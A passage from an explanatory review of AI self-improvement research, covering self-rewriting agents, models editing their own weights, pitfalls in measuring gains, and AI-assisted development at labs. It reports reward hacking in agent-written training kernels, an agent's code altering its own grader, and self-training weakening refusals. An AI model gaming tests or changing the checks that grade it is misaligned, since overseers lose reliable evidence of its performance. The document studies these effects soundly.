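The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three. Its lead over the staff-built agent was large only in the programming contests and weather forecasting, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. Much of the improvement may come from managing the agent's memory better. The starting agent put its whole history into most prompts, while the final one used short summaries, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

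The final agent also contained at least one useless part, a rule to avoid choosing solutions that had scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, they found that it had never changed a choice. Another of the agent's changes repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own private grade, and it may account for some of the rise.

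Reward hacking also became less common, although the loop did not select for that. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train. They counted a case as hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own, but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed during training. The rate fell from 55 per cent (21 cases) to 32 per cent (12), compared with 39 per cent (15) for the staff-built agent. This may simply be because the final agent's prompts included a statement that private data would decide the model's score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise.

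The main run of AIDE² produced a better research agent, but it didn't test whether the system improves itself recursively, because the staff-built agent made every change. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by giving the rewriting job to an agent from the middle of the run. Over three runs of 50 steps, that agent raised the grade to an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the staff-built agent. It got close to its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive.

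### Code that speeds up its own model's training

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, can affect the model it depends on without changing its own scaffold. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and later proposals build on the best programs. One of its tasks was to find better ways of dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks for the chips that train Gemini. Running time is a fairly safe measure for this task because block sizes affect how fast the multiplication runs but not what it is meant to compute.

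*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new method made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. These are Google's figures for its own systems. They imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. Gemini had helped to make the training of its successors slightly faster, but people still decided what to train and whether to use the new code.

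## Models that change their own weights

Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a model can also help to change its own weights, most simply by writing its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training examples and sometimes picks the training settings. An ordinary optimiser then calculates how much to change each weight and applies the changes.

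In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights read a passage and wrote notes on what followed from it. The researchers trained the model on the passage and the notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it again. They kept the notes that led to the best answers and trained the model to write more like them, a form of expert iteration. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone, 39.7 per cent with the model's first notes, and 47.0 per cent after two rounds of learning to write notes. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. On a few grid puzzles chosen to be within reach of a small model, learning to choose the training data and settings raised the success rate from 20 to 72.5 per cent.

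SEAL normally discards each update before moving to the next passage. When the researchers kept the updates and applied one after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages. The reward did not penalise this loss because it depended only on answers to questions about the current passage.

### A stronger model edits a weaker one

In November 2026, several groups used a language model instead of an optimiser to write a model's new weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT began this work with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra could freely analyse the weights in Python and try its edits on practice questions, but never saw the test questions.

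The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Astra traced the fault to a single direction in the output of two layers and removed it. Each layer adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state. If W is the matrix through which the layer writes, and u is a direction of length 1, the edit replaces W with

W − α u uᵀ W,

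where α is the share of the direction to remove. Suppose a layer was about to add (4, 3) and u is (1, 0). With α = 1 it adds (0, 3) instead, and with α = 0.05 it adds (3.8, 3).

Astra's edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total, and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Ling and colleagues tested the published edit and measured 49.5 per cent. Their result confirms that the edit works, but doesn't show that Astra could reliably find another.

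Other tests of weight editing by strong models gave mixed results. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the strong models received sixteen examples of a task and could run the smaller model up to fifty times. Their edits taught it the task about as well as fine-tuning did. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave leading models 42 tasks in editing and reading weights. The models could write small working controllers without running them, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

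### Three models that edit themselves

Three preprints then had a model edit its own weights. One is by Ling and colleagues. The others are *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), and *Recursive Self-Editing*, by Zhang and Li (2026), who call their system SelfWrite. None of the three lets the model compute gradients, the slopes that an optimiser follows.

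| | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| What the editor could see | Its weights, internal states and marked practice answers, through Python | The same, plus earlier edits and their scores | A list of its weight tables, some values and averages from those it chose, and marked practice answers |
| Rule for keeping an edit | The model decides, after one test on reserved problems | The largest gain among eight candidates on 500 hidden problems, if above zero | Enough extra right answers on two practice batches, with neither batch worse |
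| Attempts | 8 sessions, 3 edits submitted | 5 rounds of 8 candidates, 4 edits accepted | 11,580 proposals over many runs |
| Best held-out result (%) | 57.2 to 63.8 | 76.30 to 77.75 | GSM8K: 11.8 to 62.2; MATH-500: 7.0 to 32.2 |

Nobody appears to have independently replicated any of these results. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no replication of Fan and colleagues' work by 26 November.

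Fan and colleagues tested their edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and only the last two gains were statistically significant. Picking the best of three results can overstate the gain, but probably not by much here. The p-values reported for those two gains are below 1 in 100,000, so the 4.0-point gain is more than four standard errors above zero, and one standard error is less than a point. If none of the three edits had any effect, the best result would, on average, have shown a gain of less than a point.

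The table's figures for Ling and colleagues' model overstate how well a typical run does, because they come from the best three of 12 runs in each setting, picked on separate validation questions. The researchers also chose some runs before the search began and tested them regardless of how they performed. Among the preselected runs that started from the original model, the average gain was 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

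### How much of SelfWrite's gain is luck?

SelfWrite shows the effect of selection clearly because Zhang and Li report scores both on the problems used to choose edits and on problems the loop never used. In each round, the model answers 500 fresh practice problems four times each and studies the results. Eight separate sessions then each produce one edit to the weights, and each edited model answers the same 500 hidden problems four times each. The edited model with the highest score replaces the current model if it scores higher by any margin.

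The accepted edits gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, or 24, 10, 2 and 14 more right answers out of 2,000. The fifth round produced no accepted edit. Together, the edits raised accuracy on the problems used to select them by 2.50 points, from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent. On the 500 untouched problems, accuracy rose by 1.45 points, and the share of problems solved at least once in four tries rose from 82.6 to 84.8 per cent.

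The system calculates a 95 per cent interval for each candidate's gain and shows it to later editors. The paper does not report these intervals, but its scores allow a rough estimate. On the untouched problems, the original model answers correctly 76.3 per cent of the time and solves 82.6 per cent of the problems at least once in four tries. These figures fit a model that solves one problem in seven half of the time and always solves or always fails the rest. If such a model answered the 500 problems again, its score would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.42 points.

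Suppose that none of the 40 candidates helps or harms, and that their scores differ only through this variation. The loop keeps any candidate that beats the best score so far, so it ends with the highest of 41 scores, including the original model's. On average, this highest score is 2.2 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points, above the starting score. Luck could explain most of the 1.05-point difference between the two sets, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise of 2.50 points, which is nearly six standard deviations.

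The difference between the sets is consistent with selection inflation but does not prove it. A change between two models has a standard error of about 0.6 points on either set, so the interval around the gain on the untouched set runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.6 points. Two sets of this size could easily differ by a point without any selection. The estimate of 0.9 points could also be too high or too low. Luck would add less if many of the edits were harmful, because fewer would compete for the top score, and more if edits changed which problems the model could solve without changing how many.

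SelfWrite probably improved the model a little. Zhang and Li also say that every later generation produced a further improvement, but that is too strong, because the fifth produced none and the third edit's margin was two answers out of 2,000.

### What the edits repair

The best edit in Fan and colleagues' study raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, a kind of layer that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text and lets old information fade. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. On one held-out problem, the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times and reached its 16,384-token limit without answering. The edited model stopped and answered correctly.

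The model could already solve many of the problems it failed. In an earlier session with a 4,096-token limit, 80.5 per cent of its answers were cut off before they finished, but 96 per cent of those that finished were right. A repair that lets more answers finish can therefore raise the score a lot without teaching the model any mathematics.

The same fault explains most of the large gains in the 0.8-billion-weight model. Ling and colleagues found that it failed to finish about 90 per cent of questions, and that almost every answer an edit corrected was one the original model had not finished. Astra's edit followed the same pattern, according to figures in a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). After the edit, the share of answers that finished within the limit rose from about 7 to about 67 per cent, and the share that were right rose from 7.9 to 48.1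 per cent. Astra could not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely got stuck, because that model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause to remove.

A gain on problems that the original model finishes but gets wrong would be better evidence of new ability. Zhang and Li do not report how many answers ran out of tokens before and after their edits, so their gain could come from new ability or from finishing more answers. Such repairs are still useful, but a loop that works by removing faults will improve the model less as fewer faults remain.

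Fan and colleagues also tested whether their model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which cut its accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one in that matrix, and capped extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0 per cent. When the researchers applied only the cap on the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0 per cent, so the model had found the fault, but its changes to the other matrices had lowered accuracy.

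### Understanding or search?

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. For example, when Ling and colleagues listed the model's weights in layer order, 62 per cent of its valid edits fell in the first layer listed. When they used a random order, 2.9 per cent did. The model often copied numbers it had just read into its edits. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a line from a practice answer.

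They also replaced the editor with a program that drew edits at random. On GSM8K, random search reached 32.8 per cent at best, against 31.9 for self-editing under the same selection rules. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3 per cent, while random search found no improvement with the same budget and reached 13.6 per cent with about 70 per cent more attempts. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on one test, but much of the improvement came from discarding the bad ones. Ling and colleagues did not run random search in the setting that produced their highest scores, and Zhang and Li did not compare SelfWrite with random edits.

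Fan and colleagues' model compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that failed its tests. Their smaller models did much worse: the one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that models become able to rewrite themselves as they get larger. That conclusion rests on one session per smaller model, and Ling and colleagues improved a still smaller model by letting it make many proposals and selecting among them. Size may therefore matter more for recognising a useful edit without help than for producing one.

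### Starting over or building on the last edit

Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, with the original model as the editor. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gain of 6.6 points comes from a single edit and does not include the earlier gain of 4.0 points. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the sessions. If the sessions were independent, three different gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

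SelfWrite's edits build on one another, since each accepted edit stays in the weights and the edited model writes the next. But an edited model could keep finding improvements without being a better editor than the original. Zhang and Li did not have the original model edit the later versions, so their results cannot show whether the model became a better editor.

Ling and colleagues tried an editor that kept its original weights while the solver changed. On average, it did about as well as one that changed along with the solver. Further rounds greatly improved some selected models, including one that rose from 28.7 to 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, but runs chosen in advance mostly stalled. Over eight more rounds on MATH-500, one of these runs gained three points, one ended where it had started, and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 per cent.

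## Telling a real gain from a false one

SelfWrite's score rose more on the problems used to choose which edits to keep than on problems the loop never used. Testing on unused problems removes that error, but it doesn't show how much a score can change when the model hasn't changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Phantom Gains* by giving the original model the same tests as its self-trained copies. They found seven measurement mistakes, several of them standard practice, that would each have led them to a wrong conclusion.

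They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. In one version, as in STaR, the model learned from its own answers that matched the answer key. In another, it learned from its own answers that matched its most common answer to the problem. In a third, it learned from correct answers by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Learning from a stronger model should produce a real gain, so the third version checks whether the tests can detect one, although it is not self-improvement. At each test the model answered every problem 128 times, and an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B went through the same process.

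A model can improve only on problems it couldn't already solve and get worse only on those it could, so the choice of test problems limits what such a study can find. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for gains on 60 hard AIME problems and for losses on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, and also used 200 problems from MATH-500. They had predicted that majority-vote training would do the most damage where the votes were least reliable. When the model trained on the AIME problems themselves, only 26 to 30 per cent of its votes were right, yet it lost nothing, because it had solved only eight of the problems before training.

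### An untrained model that seemed to change

A common way to find out what training has changed is to have the model answer each problem once before training and once after, always choosing its most likely next token. An unchanged model should then give the same answer every time. But when Xu and colleagues ran the unchanged model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, it solved 9 problems only on the first run and 6 only on the second. If the model had been trained between the runs, these differences would have looked like abilities that training had removed and added.

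The differences come mostly from the servers that run the model. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one ended at 180 degrees, which is correct, and the other at 120. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes. Sending one request at a time cut this to 4.

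Xu and colleagues therefore used the share of 128 sampled answers that were right. A problem counts as newly solved only if this share rises to an upper threshold, and as lost only if it falls below a lower one. Between the two it keeps its previous status. The thresholds for k samples are

1/2 ± 2 · √(1/(4k)),

where the square root is the largest standard error that a share based on k samples can have. For 128 samples they are 41 and 59 per cent. By this method, the unchanged model lost one MATH-500 problem and gained none. One of the problems that it had seemed to lose was right in 90 per cent of samples both times, and one that it had seemed to gain had actually dropped from 13 to 2 per cent. On the 1,163 middling problems, 18.9 per cent changed status when the model answered once, and 0.8 per cent when the researchers used the solve rate.

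### Problems solved for the first time

The dispute over pass@k is about whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. One rule from earlier work counts a problem as newly solved if the original model failed all k tries and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this rule, the unchanged model newly solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed in its first 128 tries (28 per cent). The model trained by majority vote on the AIME problems newly solved only 3 of 21 (14 per cent).

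A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. If each try has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the model has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 128 (0.995¹²⁸) and a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. A set of problems chosen because the model failed every try will therefore include many on which it was just unlucky.

All seven false gains were single right answers among 128, so requiring two right answers removes them, but that result comes from one pair of tests. Xu and colleagues had tested the untrained model afresh at the start of each training run, so they had eleven such tests and could form 110 pairs by treating one as "before" and another as "after". Across all 110 pairs, the false rate with two right answers was 5.8 per cent, and in the worst pair it was 13.6 per cent. Majority-vote training had scored 4.8 per cent, which is indistinguishable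 from no effect.

Measuring the noise only once is itself a mistake, because even with four tests of the untrained model, the estimated false rate ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on which four the researchers used. With nine tests, the estimate stayed within 2 percentage points of the final figure.

The method that worked pools all eleven tests, giving 1,408 answers from the untrained model to each problem. Suppose none of those is right, but the trained model gets 2 of 128 right. If training had made no difference, the two right answers could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536, and the chance that both would fall in the last 128 is

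(128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535) ≈ 0.007.

With a single earlier test of 128 answers, the same chance would be 25 per cent, so the result would not be good evidence of a real gain. Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on every problem and corrected for running 60 tests at once. They then treated each of the eleven tests of the untrained model in turn as if it came after training, and the method did not flag any of the problems.

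### Long answers, small tests and single runs

The student of the larger model lost 177 of the middling problems and gained 161, which made it look like the most destructive version. But it had learned its teacher's wordy style, so more of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit. Among answers that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 84.5 per cent, while STaR's rose from 65.5 to 70.2. This comparison may favour the student, because hard problems tend to need the longest answers, but it is reason enough to disregard the count of losses.

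The paper's figures on this point are not quite consistent. It reports that 65.3 per cent of the student's answers hit the limit after one round and that such answers count as wrong, which would put accuracy at no more than 34.7 per cent. Yet it gives the student's accuracy at that stage as 61.0 per cent. Either some of the unfinished answers counted as right or the 65.3 per cent figure is too high.

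Counting gains and losses also takes a much larger test than comparing averages, because only problems near the threshold can change status. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 249 changes per method to detect the difference they saw between STaR and majority voting. A pilot study with 112 problems produced 24 changes.

Single training runs can mislead too. Xu and colleagues ran majority-vote training three times on the same data, varying only the random choices in training, and compared the results on 175 problems. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The first run alone would have looked like self-improvement, and the second like damage. STaR raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 6.9 points every time.

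Reinforcement learning with majority votes as the reward was even less stable. On the harder problems, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, one of them after a single round. In another, the accuracy of the votes rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent in the second round, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent. Wang and colleagues likewise saw no clear sign of their model's decline in measures of diversity and randomness. A builder who monitors only the signals inside the loop may therefore miss a collapse that a few test questions would reveal.

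### What remained after the corrections

For the main comparison, every version trained on the same supply of problems and kept a similar number of answers, except that the reinforcement learning version used all of its answers. The last three columns give the number of AIME problems on which the model clearly improved, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 tries:

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
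|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning on votes | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Stronger teacher, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Stronger teacher, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Stronger teacher, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

The teacher improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved, and self-training improved results on 0 to 2. The teacher also raised accuracy far more overall, so it might have raised the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. Xu and colleagues tested this with a statistical model. Beyond its larger overall effect, the teacher multiplied the odds on these 22 problems by a further factor of about 7 compared with STaR.

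The evidence is inconclusive on whether the teacher did better than self-training on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Across all runs, the teacher improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper also claims that no self-training run got more than one answer in 128 right on any of these problems. That conflicts with its own table, which counts two of them as improved by self-training, because the test requires at least two right answers to count such a problem as improved.

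Self-training also made the model worse on some problems, which its average accuracy did not show. The untrained model could solve 711 of the 1,163 middling problems. After training with STaR, it could no longer solve 106 of those 711, and after training with majority voting, it could no longer solve 88. The unchanged model lost about 8 over the same number of tests. Average accuracy with STaR still rose from 55.0 to 60.6 per cent, because the model gained 149 other problems. More than half of the losses were larger than any change the unchanged model showed.

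In one case, the model had to convert 199 to binary and count the digits. It was right in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training and in 8 of 128 afterwards. A typical wrong answer still gave the correct binary number, 11000111, but counted six ones instead of five. The wrong count had become the model's most common answer, so another round of voting would have reinforced it.

These rates would be lower on an ordinary test, because the researchers chose problems near the threshold to make changes easy to see. On MATH-500, STaR lost one problem and majority voting lost two. The finding about rarely solved problems rests on only 22 problems, one model family and three short rounds of training. The training problems were also much easier than the AIME, so the models had little chance to learn what the hard ones require. The study did not test loops that generate harder problems as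 training proceeds.

### Gains from random rewards

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the signal that the builders credit. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 and gained as follows:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
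|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

If rewarding answers by coin toss raises a model's score by 21.4 points, a 27.1-point gain from rewarding the majority answer is weak evidence that the model learned much from the votes. At most about 6 points of that gain can be due to which answers won the vote. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from coin-toss rewards or from rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested ten models with TTRL, a majority-vote method that trains on the test questions. It worked consistently on the Qwen models and often failed on the others.

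Shao and colleagues base their explanation on Qwen2.5-Math's use of Python code in its reasoning. The model writes code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it cannot run it. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code above 90 per cent.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* adds a reason why random rewards would strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, a token with a probability of 85 per cent can fall only to 68 per cent but can rise all the way to 100. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but the limit stops some of the downward ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

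Using code more often cannot by itself explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a model that used code in every answer would score 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points rather than 21.4. The model must also have become more accurate or better at presenting its answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. The Qwen model reproduced none of the endings word for word when tested on problems published after its release.

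Researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

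The memorisation is hard to dispute, but it may not explain the whole effect. The generated problems are long calculations, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with them, even if the model had never seen a MATH-500 problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effects of random rewards differed greatly depending on whether a prompt of otherwise random tokens included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in a Llama model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards combined with GRPO's limit on updates mainly change how varied the model's choices are. Less variety does not explain the gains by itself, because a model can also settle on poor answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the question as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings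 and models.

Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain therefore only brought the model back to what it could already do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a well-chosen prompt.

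Model families differ in what they have memorised, which useful habits they already have and how badly the test's format suits them. Any of these can raise a model's score even when the reward carries no useful information. Testing a second model family and adding a run with random rewards are good protection, since a loop that really learns from its evaluator should also improve the second family and should beat the random-reward run.

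### How a held-out set wears out

Even new problems lose their value if the builders keep using the results to decide what to do next. Suppose a held-out set has 200 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns only the total score of each. They reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then answer each question the way most of the sheets do. The combined sheet scores about 71 per cent on those 200 questions, but only 50 per cent on any others.

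This works because each score reveals a little about the answers. After the reversals, the average sheet gets 52.8 per cent of the answers right, and a majority vote over 100 such sheets combines these slight advantages. A developer who chooses prompts, settings and saved models by their scores on one held-out set does something similar, though more slowly and without meaning to.

Adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, offers a remedy called Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015. The builders never see the held-out set. They submit each model to a program, which compares its score on practice problems with its score on the held-out ones:

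1. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the practice score.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added. It also blurs the threshold slightly, so that nobody can work out the exact score.
3. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a budget. When the budget runs out, the builders need new held-out problems.

In the example, suppose there are also 200 practice questions and the threshold is 15 points. The difference between a random sheet's two scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the program nearly always returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out answers. Combining the sheets by their practice scores then gives a result that scores about 71 per cent on the practice questions and about 50 per cent on the held-out ones. This gap of about 21 points exceeds the threshold,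 so the program reports the lower score. The formal guarantees require much larger sets than those in this example.

The practice and held-out problems must also come from the same source. When a model writes its own practice problems, the builders would have to set aside a separate practice sample for this purpose. The method also doesn't catch memorised test problems, because they raise both scores together. It is simpler to replace the held-out set each time if a program can generate new problems, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic.

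### Losses outside the measure

Training a model on mathematics in a loop does not ensure that it keeps its other abilities or its safety. Xu and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2026), who compared closed self-training loops with training on correct answers and found a persistent gap, described in their title as one of generalisation. Xu and colleagues also cite *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2026), among other work, for evidence that self-training can weaken a model's safety. Such losses are easy to miss if nobody tests for them, but a poor test can also show a loss that did not happen.

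Xu and colleagues' first safety test consisted of ten harmful requests. After STaR training, the model seemed to refuse 10 percentage points fewer of them, which agreed with the earlier reports. With 50 requests the effect disappeared. They ran the larger test three times on the same saved models, and the refusal rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Training | First test | Second test | Third test |
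|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The second of the three tests of majority voting gave a statistically significant result on its own, but the other two don't support it, and the model was the same in all three. Relying on that one result is the last of the seven mistakes, and it would have produced a publishable safety finding.

The larger test does not show that self-training is safe either. The model answered each request four times, but its answers to the same request tend to agree, so 200 answers carry much less information than 200 separate requests would. With 50 requests, the test can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 240 requests, because halving the detectable change requires four times as many. The test also counted only explicit refusals, so a model that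 began to deflect harmful requests politely would have seemed less safe.

### The least evidence that a claim should bring

How much evidence a claim of self-improvement needs depends on what it asserts. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training runs and an untrained copy that goes through every test, with the uncertainty stated. Those are sensible requirements for any claim, along with a starting model that has had a good prompt and an equal number of tries. The more specific claims need more:

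| Claim | Least additional evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has improved at the task | A gain on problems that are newer than the model and guided no earlier choice |
| The loop's own signal caused the gain | A clearly smaller gain from the same training with random rewards, and a similar result in a second model family |
| The model can solve problems that were out of its reach | Repeated successes on problems that the original model failed in more than 1,000 tries, beyond what an unchanged model shows |
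| The gain cost nothing important | A count of the problems lost, and tests of safety and other skills that are large enough to detect a loss that would matter |
| The model has become a better improver | Better results than the original improver gets from the same starting material and budget |

Claims about an agent that rewrites its own code should also be tested on hidden tasks, because many of the gains on public tests described earlier did not carry over to hidden ones. In any self-improvement loop, someone should also read a sample of the outputs, because a faulty checker grades answers to new problems as badly as answers to old ones.

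Few of these checks are expensive. Xu and colleagues spent about $3,200 on their study, and 13 per cent of that went on measuring the noise, building the test sets and running the safety and general-knowledge tests. The repeated tests of the untrained model were mostly free, because each training run already began with one.

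## AI systems that help to build their successors

The largest self-improvement loops run inside the companies that develop leading models. AI systems there write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next version, though people still direct the work. In an early example, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Outsiders cannot rerun most of this work, so nearly all the evidence is figures the companies publish about themselves.

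### What the companies count

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published the most figures. By June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By November, Claude's share had passed 90 per cent, according to a company filing covered in The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. These figures measure how much code is produced and how much of it Claude writes, not how much the code improves the next model. The amount of code shipped can also rise because engineers accept code that is longer than necessary.

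Anthropic also gives its models the code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models' speedups are good evidence of engineering skill, because running time is hard to fake if the trained model has to come out the same. But a 52-fold gain is possible only when the original code is slow. Experts have already tuned the code that trains leading models, so it contains far less waste.

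In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

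Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and models tend to rate their own work leniently. If Claude led 15 per cent of the tasks, and the rater identified all of those but also wrongly credited Claude with leading 13 per cent of the rest, the index would be 26 per cent. A constant error of this kind could not produce the rise since February, because the index would have been about 13 per cent even when Claude led nothing. A rater that became more lenient with each new version could produce some of the rise.

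OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced scientist several days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

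### From more code to faster progress

Making one part of a job faster helps only until the other parts hold it up. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and becomes eight times as fast. The project then runs 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Anthropic has met this limit in practice. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, people's review of Claude's code has become the new bottleneck.

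Estimating the overall effect therefore requires a measure of progress itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The main estimates come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), apart from the figure for code:

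| Measure | Speed-up | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per quarter, compared with before 2025 | About 8 times | Anthropic |
| How much faster staff felt they worked with the newest model | Up to 12 times | Informal staff polls |
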